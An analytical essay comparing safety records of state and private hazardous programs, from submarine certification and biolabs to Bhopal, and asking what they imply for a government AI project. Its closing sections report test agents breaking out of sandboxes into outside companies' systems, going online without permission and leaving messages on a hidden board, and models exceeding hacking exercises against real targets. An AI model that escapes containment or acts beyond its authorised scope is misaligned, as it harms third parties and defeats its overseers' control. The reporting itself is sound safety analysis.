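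The Navy counts Scorpion separately because SUBSAFE had not certified it, so the Navy can say that it has never lost a certified submarine. Sullivan added that the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

That is a fair way to judge the certification, but the same test should apply to the earlier losses. They include S-51 and S-4, which the U.S. Navy says sank in the 1920s after other ships rammed them. SUBSAFE might not have saved those either. It is simpler to count every loss. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the four decades after Thresher, and it lost one. Better designs and training may explain part of the improvement, but it is much too large to result from how the losses are counted.

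### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to the structures, systems and parts that keep a submarine watertight or help it recover from flooding. It doesn't cover the submarine's ability to carry out its mission, and other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

Before a submarine can operate without restrictions, the Navy must certify its design, materials, construction and testing. Every piece of work on a critical part needs a record, such as a weld form or a test result, signed by the person responsible. Without that evidence the Navy will not certify the part, Sullivan said, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done." The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the repair the same way.

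Auditors check a sample of the records and the installed equipment on every new submarine and after every major overhaul. They also audit the organizations that do the work, including contractors and the Navy's own headquarters.

Three separate authorities have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions, and a safety office runs the audits. Any of the three can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem, whereas nobody at Baikonur had the power to stop Nedelin.

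This oversight is not fully independent, because all three authorities belong to the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, and the safety office is in the directorate that supports submarines already in service. But the safety staff do not work for the manager whose schedule their decisions might delay.

SUBSAFE also tries to keep people afraid of another Thresher. In annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it happened.

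Even so, the program decayed. In the mid-1980s, audits found discrepancies and some critical components failed, so the Navy's chief engineer appointed a senior group to investigate. The reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success," and noticed that people were beginning to treat the standards as goals. This looks like the early stages of normalization of deviance. The loss of Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent, but the Navy had already started it, without having lost another submarine. The CDC and Dugway examined themselves as thoroughly only after they had been publicly embarrassed.

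### Rickover's organization

Naval Reactors belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. NASA (2003) studied it as part of an exchange of safety practices that began before the loss of Columbia. The program's director is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, the longest of any military post. The organization is responsible for a reactor's whole life, including research, design, crew training, operation and disposal. If its engineers accept a bad design, their own organization will have to deal with the problems for decades. The reactor in a new Virginia-class submarine, for example, has to last 33 years without refueling.

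Bad news can reach the director by several routes. About 40 people report to him directly. The heads of field offices and the main contractors write to him every two weeks, and the captain of each nuclear-powered ship writes at least once a quarter. He also gets a copy of every official letter when a headquarters engineer drafts it, and can put it on hold. If two engineers cannot agree on a decision, the one who objects writes a dissent and the director considers both views.

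Crews must report departures from normal operation and say how they will prevent a repeat. In 1991 Congress's auditors read more than 1,700 of these reports, out of 12,000 from the program's nine land-based reactors. Most described trivial events, such as blown fuses and loose wires. Naval Reactors sends the reports to other parts of the program so that staff there can learn from them. A program can evidently keep secrets from outsiders and still share incident reports internally. Biopreparat, which was also secret, forbade its staff to circulate reports about accidents that had killed people.

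The director of the Navy's reactor program personally interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor, and crews get more than a year of training before they qualify. By 2003 more than 5,000 people in the program had attended a seminar on the Challenger disaster, based partly on Vaughan's book. The main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses, whereas the companies running Los Alamos could earn millions of dollars for meeting weapons deadlines.

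Unlike SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors puts program management, technical standards and safety under one person. Its safety section has no special veto, because everyone is supposed to be responsible for safety. Nedelin had the same combination of powers at Baikonur, but the director of Naval Reactors has better reasons to be careful, since he stays for years and answers for the results. Still, a great deal depends on choosing the right director, and an eight-year term could also protect a careless one.

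### The Columbia board's comparison with NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with both Navy programs, and NASA came out worse on almost every point. Because NASA is a civilian agency that works largely in public, the comparison is some evidence against the view that secrecy and military control are the main dangers.

At NASA, the shuttle program controlled both engineering and safety, so the people checking its work were not independent of it. Its safety requirements were clear, but its managers could waive them more easily than Navy managers could. Engineers who disagreed had trouble being heard. Naval Reactors had taught thousands of people about the Challenger accident, while NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

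The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that the people who set and waive technical requirements be independent of program managers and have an equal voice. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research center that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Launches that the corporation helped verify failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, although differences between the rockets could explain some of the gap.

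The board chose these organizations because they had succeeded. That makes it hard to tell which of their practices mattered, since a program that failed might have had many of the same ones. Spaceflight may also be harder. The shuttles had spent only about three years in orbit, while the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience.

The board may have been too generous in describing SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure. Two months later, Sullivan told Congress that staff cuts had left him worried about the Navy's ability to properly oversee submarine construction and maintenance.

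### Soviet submarine reactors

The Soviet Navy is a closer comparison than NASA, because it also operated secret military reactors at sea. Its record was much worse.

K-19 was the first of a new class of nuclear submarines armed with ballistic missiles. The shipyard laid it down in October 1958 and completed it in July 1960. A year later, in the North Atlantic, one of its reactors lost its coolant. The reactor had no backup cooling system, so crew members had to improvise one in intense radiation, and eight of them died within a month.

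In February 1965, workers loading fuel into another submarine, K-11, had two accidents five days apart. The people lifting the reactor's cover had not followed their instructions, and someone decided to continue after the first accident. Nobody died. On August 10, 1985, the crew refueling K-431 at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, also made a mistake while lifting a reactor cover, and the resulting explosion killed ten men. The 1965 accidents were a warning that the Soviet Navy either did not learn from or forgot.

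The American and Soviet navies both belonged to the state, prepared for the same war, and hid their reactors' workings from outsiders. State ownership and a military purpose therefore cannot explain why the Soviet Navy had fatal reactor accidents and the US Navy had none. The comparison is less conclusive about secrecy, because American admirals had to explain the loss of Thresher to Congress and outside agencies sometimes inspected their facilities. It is also weak evidence about urgency, because the Soviet Navy was trying to catch up with the US Navy, whose first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, had gone to sea in 1955.

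### How much of the record is the Navy's own

The American accidents may simply be better hidden, since most of the evidence comes from the program itself. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, report that nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem of radiation in a year since 1979, compared with a federal limit of 5 rem for workers. They also say that the program has never had a radiation exposure serious enough to require a formal accident investigation board. But all three work for the program, and its director approved the report.

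The cited outside reviews are old. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health examined one naval shipyard in 1983 and thought that unreported accidents were extremely unlikely. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991) found that the program had adequate procedures for protecting workers and the environment.

The program has also repeatedly widened its definition of an "incident" to include smaller mistakes. This is good for learning, but the number of incidents therefore cannot be used to judge whether safety has improved. Since 2023 the program has left veterans' new claims for radiation injury out of its main table, because it considers the government's decisions on them unscientific. In 2025 alone the Department of Veterans Affairs granted 128 such claims, compared with 73 awards in the table for the program's entire history. The Navy may well be right about the science,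 since most of these veterans had received very low doses, but the program is not an ideal keeper of its own record if it leaves out claims it disagrees with.

The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General reviewed the naval reactors program after a former employee complained. *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016) found nothing to suggest that the program's safety practices were inadequate. But the program is exempt from the department's main nuclear safety rule and sets its own standards. In 2011 it compared those standards with the rule and found several major differences. By 2016 it had dealt with two of them and postponed work on the rest until 2017 because of other priorities. Los Alamos also postponed safety work, though its problems were far more serious.

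NASA's study isn't fully independent evidence either. A Naval Reactors official helped develop and verify the study's description of the program, and Sullivan said the exchange had so far been almost entirely the Navy describing itself to NASA.

These are good reasons to be cautious about the small lapses, but much weaker reasons to suspect that the Navy has hidden a disaster. It could not conceal the loss of a submarine for long, and an explosion like the one on K-431 would have contaminated an American harbor. Past surveys of such harbors by the Environmental Protection Agency agreed with the Navy's results.

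### Mature machinery and measurable safety

The Navy has been building similar reactors for seven decades, and it writes what it learns into the requirements for the next design. A program working on something new has no such experience to draw on. Around 1979, however, Naval Reactors reported 26 years without a reactor accident, counting from the first run of the land-based prototype for Nautilus. If that is accurate, the program was safe even while its technology was new, which long experience does not explain.

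Rickover's engineers had the advantage of knowing fairly well what they had to prevent. A reactor must stay cool and keep its radioactive material inside. A pipe joint must hold at a known pressure, and an inspector can test it without destroying it. SUBSAFE's records are useful because the tests behind them measure the right thing. Dugway also had certificates, but the test behind them could miss living anthrax spores. Stricter paperwork would not have fixed that, and it would do little for a new kind of research, including work on AI, until someone had found a test that measured the right thing.

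## What the cases share and whether state ownership explains it

The seven programs differed in nearly everything people blame for accidents in state laboratories: secrecy, deadlines, military control and weak supervision. The table compares them on these points, how each failure came to light, and what changed afterwards.

| Program | Secrecy | Mission urgency | Military purpose | Independent oversight | How the failure surfaced | What changed |
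| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baikonur, 1960 | High, but mostly after the explosion | Severe | Yes | None | Around a hundred deaths; no account in official Soviet media until 1989 | New safety advice; first flight about three months later |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Extreme, even toward local doctors | Little evidence of it | Yes | None | Unexplained deaths; outside scientists traced the source in the 1990s | Production moved to Stepnogorsk |
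| Biopreparat, 1970s to 1992 | Extreme, even among its own staff | High | Yes, under a civilian name | None | Defectors | Many institutes switched to civilian work |
| Los Alamos, 2005 onward | Moderate; many published criticisms | Moderate, now rising | Yes | A board that could advise and publish but not stop work | Government inspectors and staff | Partial shutdown of nearly four years; new contractor |
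| CDC, 2014 | Low | Ordinary deadlines | No | Partial; the CDC helps run its own regulator | Staff and a partner laboratory | Closures, a halt to shipments, outside advisers |
| Army biodefense, 2015 and 2019 | Moderate | Little | Defensive | A civilian regulator able to close laboratories | A customer's test; CDC inspectors | Discipline, new management at Dugway, eight months of restrictions at Fort Detrick |
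| US Navy submarines and reactors | High toward the public, low among staff | Some, before the loss of Thresher | Yes | Partial; separate internal authorities, Congress and outside reviews | The loss of Thresher | SUBSAFE |

Most of these programs were military, so most of the accidents were too, as we would expect. How often a condition appears among the failures is very weak evidence about whether it caused them. It is more useful to look for accidents that happened without the condition, and for programs that stayed safe despite it.

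### Secrecy toward the public and secrecy inside

Secrecy explains the accidents poorly. In 2014, CDC staff gave colleagues anthrax that might have been alive, although the agency had no military secrets to protect. The Navy's reactor program has a very good record despite keeping many military secrets.

Who is denied information matters a great deal. Naval Reactors shares incident reports among its own staff, while Biopreparat kept them from its own directors, and the army at Sverdlovsk hid its leak from the city's doctors. Secrecy did harm in both Soviet cases because it kept information from people who needed to act on it, not just from newspapers and foreign governments. An open organization can have a milder form of this problem, as the CDC did when news of the contaminated flu virus moved slowly up its hierarchy.

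Secrecy toward the public probably does harm more slowly, by removing a reason to improve. The American biological weapons program is an example. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a survey by David Manheim and Gregory Lewis, cites a later review of the program's medical records that found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, about 16 a year. Three people died after separate accidents at Fort Detrick in 1951, 1959 and 1964, and the deaths became public only when Congress pressed the Army toward the end of the Vietnam War. An open program would also have had many infections, because modern safety equipment was not yet routine and many vaccines did not exist, but it would have had more trouble continuing with 16 a year.

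The Navy had to answer to Congress, so its record doesn't show whether a completely secret program can be safe. A program that hid everything from outsiders and never had an accident would leave little public trace. The lack of a known example is therefore weak evidence that such a program is impossible.

### Urgency and military purpose

Mission urgency is a more plausible cause. It put a crowd beside a fueled rocket at Baikonur, it seems to have exhausted the staff at Vector, and it sent Thresher to sea with most of its pipe joints untested. In the CDC's flu laboratory, the hurry was only to get to a staff meeting.

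Urgency is still neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety failure. Dugway certified live anthrax as dead for a decade, and investigators mentioned no deadline. The smallpox vials in Bethesda sat on a shelf for years because nobody felt any urgency to check them. Rickover's engineers built the first naval reactors during an arms race with no reported reactor accident.

Haste was most dangerous when the person in a hurry outranked everyone who might have objected, as at Baikonur and in Biopreparat. SUBSAFE's separate authorities guard against that. The evidence for this pattern comes from a handful of cases, some known mainly from the memories of people with reputations to protect. Still, the pattern fits the evidence better than the idea that haste alone is fatal.

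Military purpose does not explain why some of these organizations were safer than others. Retests found live anthrax in samples from Dugway but not in those from three other military laboratories, and the American Navy had a better safety record than the Soviet Navy.

State ownership does explain why many of the hazards existed. Governments made anthrax by the ton and plutonium cores because they wanted weapons, and nobody would have made them for a civilian reason. The organizations then varied in how well they contained these hazards.

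### Military drift is mostly a separate harm

The main danger of military drift comes from the weapons rather than from accidents, so it remains even if a public health service does its weapons research in a perfectly safe laboratory.

The cases give little support to the idea that drift causes accidents. The clearest example of drift, the Soviet anti-plague service, has no known accident resulting from its change of purpose. Biopreparat had several accidents but had not drifted, and Fort Detrick, which had moved away from weapons, still had serious lapses in 2019.

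Drift could indirectly make accidents more likely. People who do not know what the new work is for, like most directors in the anti-plague service, cannot judge its dangers. New military work could also bring secrecy and deadlines to staff who were used to neither. This seems plausible, but none of the seven cases documents an accident that happened this way.

### Cutter, Bhopal and Pirbright

Some of the best-documented accidents at private firms closely resemble those in state programs. If state ownership were the main problem, private firms with similar hazards should have a noticeably better safety record.

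In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a California company, was one of six firms approved to make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. The vaccine should have contained only killed virus, but some of Cutter's batches contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 120,000 people received contaminated doses. The virus severely paralyzed 164 people and killed 10, and some of the victims had caught it from vaccinated children.

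This was a rushed civilian project. The government licensed the vaccine on April 12, the same day scientists declared it safe, and Cutter recalled its product on April 27, according to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*. Dhawan and colleagues attribute the quick approval to political pressure. They add that Swedish researchers had already presented evidence that Salk's method of killing the virus did not work. Regulators could not check every batch themselves and relied on the manufacturers.

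According to Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, Cutter followed the guidelines of the time and sold only batches that had passed the recommended tests. Those tests were not very good at detecting leftover live virus. Dugway had much the same problem with anthrax 60 years later. Manheim and Lewis report that in 2004, researchers at a children's hospital in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with supposedly dead anthrax, and 49 of them quickly died. A drug company, an Army base and a hospital all wrongly believed a pathogen was dead, so this mistake has little to do with who owns the laboratory.

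Private firms also keep secrets. Dhawan and colleagues report that a vaccine made by another manufacturer, Wyeth, caused 37 cases of polio, and that the report on those cases was kept confidential, even from public health authorities.

The Bhopal accident was far deadlier. On the night of December 2, 1984, more than 40 tons of poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, estimates that 3,800 people died immediately and cites estimates as high as 10,000 for the first few days. Even the lower figure is several times the known deaths from accidents in all seven state programs combined.

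A plant that its owners no longer want can evidently be as dangerous as one whose owners are desperate for results. At Bhopal, demand for the pesticide had fallen, the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and the company was trying to get rid of it. Nobody was racing to meet a deadline, but managers had cut staffing, training and maintenance, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. Broughton reports that the systems for cooling the storage tank, neutralizing escaping gas and burning it off were all out of use on the night of the leak.

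Union Carbide ran its West Virginia plant to much higher standards than the sister plant in Bhopal, so neither private ownership at Bhopal nor state ownership at Sverdlovsk can explain the accident there on its own. The Indian government also owned 22 percent of the subsidiary that ran the Bhopal plant, and local officials knew about the safety problems but did not want to burden a large employer.

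As at Sverdlovsk, hospitals treated patients without knowing exactly what had made them ill or what it would do to them. More than twenty years later, Broughton writes, the company had still not said exactly what was in the gas cloud.

The escape of foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright, in southern England, comes closest of the recorded cases to a controlled comparison. Two organizations worked with the same strain on the same site, under the same government licensing system. The Institute for Animal Health, which depended heavily on government money, used small amounts of the virus in experiments. Merial, a private company, grew it on an industrial scale to make vaccine. In August 2007 the disease broke out among cattle on nearby farms.

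Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, had very little doubt that the virus came from either Merial or the institute, and thought it had most likely leaked from their old, shared drains. Genetic tests could not show which, because the outbreak strain differed from Merial's virus at five genetic positions and from the institute's at six.

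Spratt thought Merial was the more likely source, as it handled far more virus and had not convinced him that its disinfection was fully effective. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also thought that live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, but it found that the company had met its duty to treat its waste, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). The virus probably never reached the final treatment plant, which the institute managed and which was supposed to kill whatever was left.

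Each organization was better than the other in some ways. Merial's buildings were state of the art, while the institute's laboratories fell well short of the expected standard. But Merial's site director was also its lead biological safety officer, so the same person ran the business and decided whether it was safe. The institute's own safety officer apparently did not know that Merial's waste was likely to contain live virus.

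People had worried about the drains for years, and the institute, Merial and the environment ministry had discussed replacing them but had not found the money. Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, could not tell who was ultimately responsible for biosecurity across the site. The ministry licensed and inspected the site, but also paid for about 65 percent of the institute's work there. Merial had written about the state of the drains, and Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator would at least have asked for confirmation that they worked. Early estimates put the cost of the outbreak at more than £100 million.

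The accident probably required both a company that let live virus into the drains and public bodies that failed to repair them. It does not seem to show that either private or state ownership is safer.

Ownership affects who can punish a failure, but not consistently. Dugway avoided a fine because it was state-owned. A jury made Cutter pay damages even though it did not find the company negligent, which should have frightened every other vaccine maker. But when Union Carbide settled over Bhopal for $470 million, its share price rose 7 percent.

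### What the accident lists can show

Cutter and Bhopal show that private firms are not always safer. Determining which kind of owner is safer on average would require accident rates, which the published lists of laboratory accidents do not provide.

Manheim and Lewis list 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which people or animals were exposed to highly dangerous pathogens, by accident or on purpose. They searched academic papers, news stories, books and official records, but not systematically. An earlier review of academic papers had found only three of the 71. Most of the incidents were in the United States, which does a lot of this research and lets outsiders request government records. A group called the Sunshine Project used such requests to find many of the university accidents from 2003 to 2006. The list is useful as a minimum count, but it has mistakes. For instance, it classifies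 smallpox as a bacterium and gives more than 100 deaths for Sverdlovsk, where Meselson's team could document 66.

The incident on the list that infected the most people cannot be attributed to any owner. In 1977, an influenza strain that had not circulated since the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and infected millions of people. Scientists are nearly certain that humans reintroduced it, but nobody knows whether it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

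*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) counted 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Half of the infections were with one kind of salmonella, and 109 of those came from a single American outbreak among students and laboratory workers in 38 states. The infection figures therefore reflect teaching laboratories more than places like Dugway.

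The list of escapes is more relevant. Blacksell and colleagues sorted them by type of laboratory, not by owner, but at least eight of the 16 happened in laboratories that clearly belonged to governments, including the CDC and Dugway. Governments keep many of the most dangerous pathogens, so this count alone doesn't show that their laboratories are less safe. The escape that infected the most people, more than 10,000, came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, rather than a research laboratory.

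The totals also depend heavily on how researchers search. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, found 712 infections from 2000 to 2024, more than twice as many as Blacksell and colleagues found. The three extra years it covers are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

An anonymous survey in Belgium gives some idea of how many laboratory infections are never made public. Laboratory staff reported between 74 and 95 such infections for 2007 to 2012. Before the survey, the public record had contained three, according to Manheim and Lewis.

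### How reporting bias can reverse a comparison

Suppose a government laboratory has 10 accidents in a year and reports nine of them, while a company doing the same amount of the same work has 20 and reports four. Because the laboratory reports its accidents more honestly, the published figures make it look more than twice as dangerous as the company, when it actually has half as many accidents.

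Even if every accident were reported, the totals alone would not allow a fair comparison. Suppose the government laboratory has 10 accidents in 100,000 hours of work with dangerous pathogens, while the company has five in 20,000 hours. The company has half as many accidents, but its rate is 25 per 100,000 hours, two and a half times the government's. A fair comparison requires knowing how much work each did, what share of its accidents it reported, and which pathogens it handled, because an hour of work with smallpox carries different risks from an hour with salmonella.

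Canada comes closer than most countries to having the data needed to compare government and private laboratories. Since late 2015, every laboratory licensed to handle human pathogens has had to report exposures to a national surveillance system. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) found that government public health laboratories averaged 165.3 incidents per 1,000 licenses per year from 2016 to 2023, while private companies averaged 11.5.

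The kind of work seems to matter more than the owner. Government environmental health laboratories averaged only 10.5, slightly less than the companies, so the fourteenfold difference is not strong evidence against governments. Public health laboratories culture samples from sick people, often before anyone knows what is in them. The number of licenses is also a poor measure of how much work a sector does, since a license can cover a large laboratory or a small one.

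Counting the people affected makes the gap look much smaller. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) found in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* that between 2016 and 2024 incidents affected 124 people in government public health laboratories and 100 in private companies. In each group, four had a confirmed or suspected infection.

The companies might still be hiding accidents. If they reported only the serious ones, their reports should contain few trivial incidents, but the largest group of people affected at companies had been in incidents of negligible severity. This is weak evidence against under-reporting, because each facility rates the severity of its own incidents, and a company could also fail to report accidents of every kind. Tran and colleagues say nobody can tell how much under-reporting occurs in each sector. They also warn against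 using their figures to measure risk to workers, because Canadian laboratories do not have to say how many people they employ.

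## How far the accidents count against a state AI project

People who want the US government to take over frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, agree on little else, with some worried about China and others about billionaires. They and their opponents rarely mention accidents in state laboratories.

### The case for state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state AI project in 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some kind of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He thought the leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon through contracts, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and he did not expect literal nationalization. Of the seven programs, this would look most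 like Los Alamos, which a contractor runs for the government.

Aschenbrenner thinks a startup cannot keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should personally command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also argues that competing companies will be tempted to neglect safety precautions, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to slow down. He is "not confident" that a government project would handle the safety decisions competently. He recalls that the government committee set up after Einstein's 1939 letter about the atomic bomb gave the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000, and only after months of waiting. But he thinks startups would be worse.

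The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put more emphasis on speed. In its 2024 report, it called for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes that line and adds that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

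The left's case for nationalizing AI companies is about who holds power. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He points to a draft bill from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, under which regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do about $1 billion of damage. He also complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to attract investors, because they cannot see inside the companies. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says the owners should get no compensation and suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

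Other proposals would give the public ownership without a state project. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares to a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would nationalize the industry if taxpayers have to bail it out. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in March 2026 that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project (Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*).

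### The case against it

Adam Thierer objects to government control on economic grounds. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and that innovation would suffer. He opposes "soft" nationalization through government shareholdings as well as outright ownership, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations. This is a serious argument about prosperity and freedom, but where accidents are concerned it could favor a state project, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might welcome a slow, bureaucratic developer.

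Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson are more worried about power. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they conclude that merging the Western efforts into one is "probably net bad," though they are very uncertain. A single project would have no Western rival and would be closely tied to the government. They ask what would stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough. They doubt it would even reduce racing, because China would probably speed up in response.

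They also argue that with only one project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to notice malpractice and a reason to expose it. The laboratory accidents support this argument. A private company discovered that anthrax from Dugway was live, and poultry scientists at another federal department found that flu virus from the CDC was contaminated. Both had the skill and materials to run their own tests.

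Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading policymakers, because much of the harm from AI would come later and elsewhere, when people misuse a model a company has released, and nobody releases nuclear weapons to the public. But she finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person too much power. This warning weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about chief executives, because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The Manhattan Project also offers little reassurance about democratic control. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

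Bostrom, a philosopher, would leave AI development to private companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government would not own the companies, but it could block a product or shut down development until the companies met safety standards. So a person can reject a state project without trusting the companies to regulate themselves.

### The argument from accidents

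None of these critics relies mainly on the history of weapons and biodefense laboratories. Someone who did could argue as follows:

1. Governments have had grave accidents when they ran dangerous research.
2. Secrecy, mission urgency and military control caused those accidents.
3. A state AI project would be secret, urgent and military.
4. AI is enough like weapons and pathogens for the same conditions to do similar harm.
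5. Private companies would have fewer or milder accidents with the same technology.
6. Therefore the government should not develop frontier AI itself.

The first premise is true. The second is about half true. Deadlines did harm when the person in a hurry outranked everyone else, and secrecy did harm when it kept information from staff or doctors, but military control explained little of the harm.

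The best evidence for the third premise comes from people who want a state project. Aschenbrenner expects the researchers to work in a secure facility, under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, with less freedom to quit. The commission included the race in its description of the program. A state project could be different. Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style proposal would be public and civilian, though NASA, which is also public and civilian, lost two shuttles.

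Aschenbrenner gives an example of the choices such a project would face. Safety tests on a new model look ambiguous, and someone suggests delaying the next round of training by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He thinks this shows the need for a serious chain of command. The example also sounds a lot like Baikonur, where a serious chain of command, with Nedelin at the top, did not prevent the accident.

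He could reply that a single project with a big lead would be under less pressure than several companies competing closely. That is possible, and it is the best safety argument for merging them. Hadshar and Davidson answer that if the government justifies the project as a way to beat China, pausing it will be politically difficult even with a big lead. The R-16 accident is some evidence for their view, since Nedelin would not wait to drain the rocket even though he was months ahead of the original schedule.

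The third premise therefore holds for the proposals most people have in mind. The fifth is in much more trouble.

### The companies' own accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on hacking tasks. The agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI describes this as the most severe activity of its kind that it has found. A research model that only the company's own staff could use was mainly responsible.

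*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal team had already seen agents going online without permission and leaving messages on an improvised board. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same board, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The company also found that during training it had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

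People at OpenAI saw a sign that the containment was not working and carried on, like the Dugway worker who threw away one bad tube in 2007 and certified the rest. Sabin mentions no deadline, and no military secret was involved.

OpenAI then slowed its model development to overhaul its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Both steps are to its credit, though it was also under outside pressure. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. State attorneys general would probably have much less success with a classified federal project, just as the inspector general achieved nothing by fining Dugway.

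Anthropic's accidents were less dramatic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the saved records of what its models had done. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, and found it only in August while gathering transcripts to share with an outside evaluator. It told everyone affected, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

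The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, had the same kind of accident. It gave one of Anthropic's models a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident in August 2026 and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

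These incident rates are almost no evidence of whether governments or companies are more careful. The British testers had an incident in about a fifth of their runs, while Anthropic found four in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. But the two organizations were counting different things, and most of Anthropic's transcripts showed no sign that the model had been online. The incidents do show that a company and a state institute can both connect a hacking model to the real internet, the company by mistake and the institute on purpose.

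The same caution applies to the biggest number in circulation. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an evaluator would consider a problem. Most are not known to have harmed anyone. Some came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave, and companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. A laboratory that tested less would find fewer cases and might be more dangerous. The number should worry people less than the fact that many of these cases were still secret when Mills wrote.

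### Fears inside the companies and reviews from outside

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios about the companies' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Employees feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

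People who are content with their employer's safety practices seldom call a reporter, so the anonymous sources are self-selected, but two dozen is still a lot of people. They complain about profit. People inside a state project might complain about China or the president instead, but the pressure on safety staff would be much the same. The companies are also in a hurry. Mills quotes a September post by the head of Anthropic's alignment work, the effort to make models behave as intended, who wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." Company employees can at least talk to reporters, while an employee of a classified project might go to prison for doing so.

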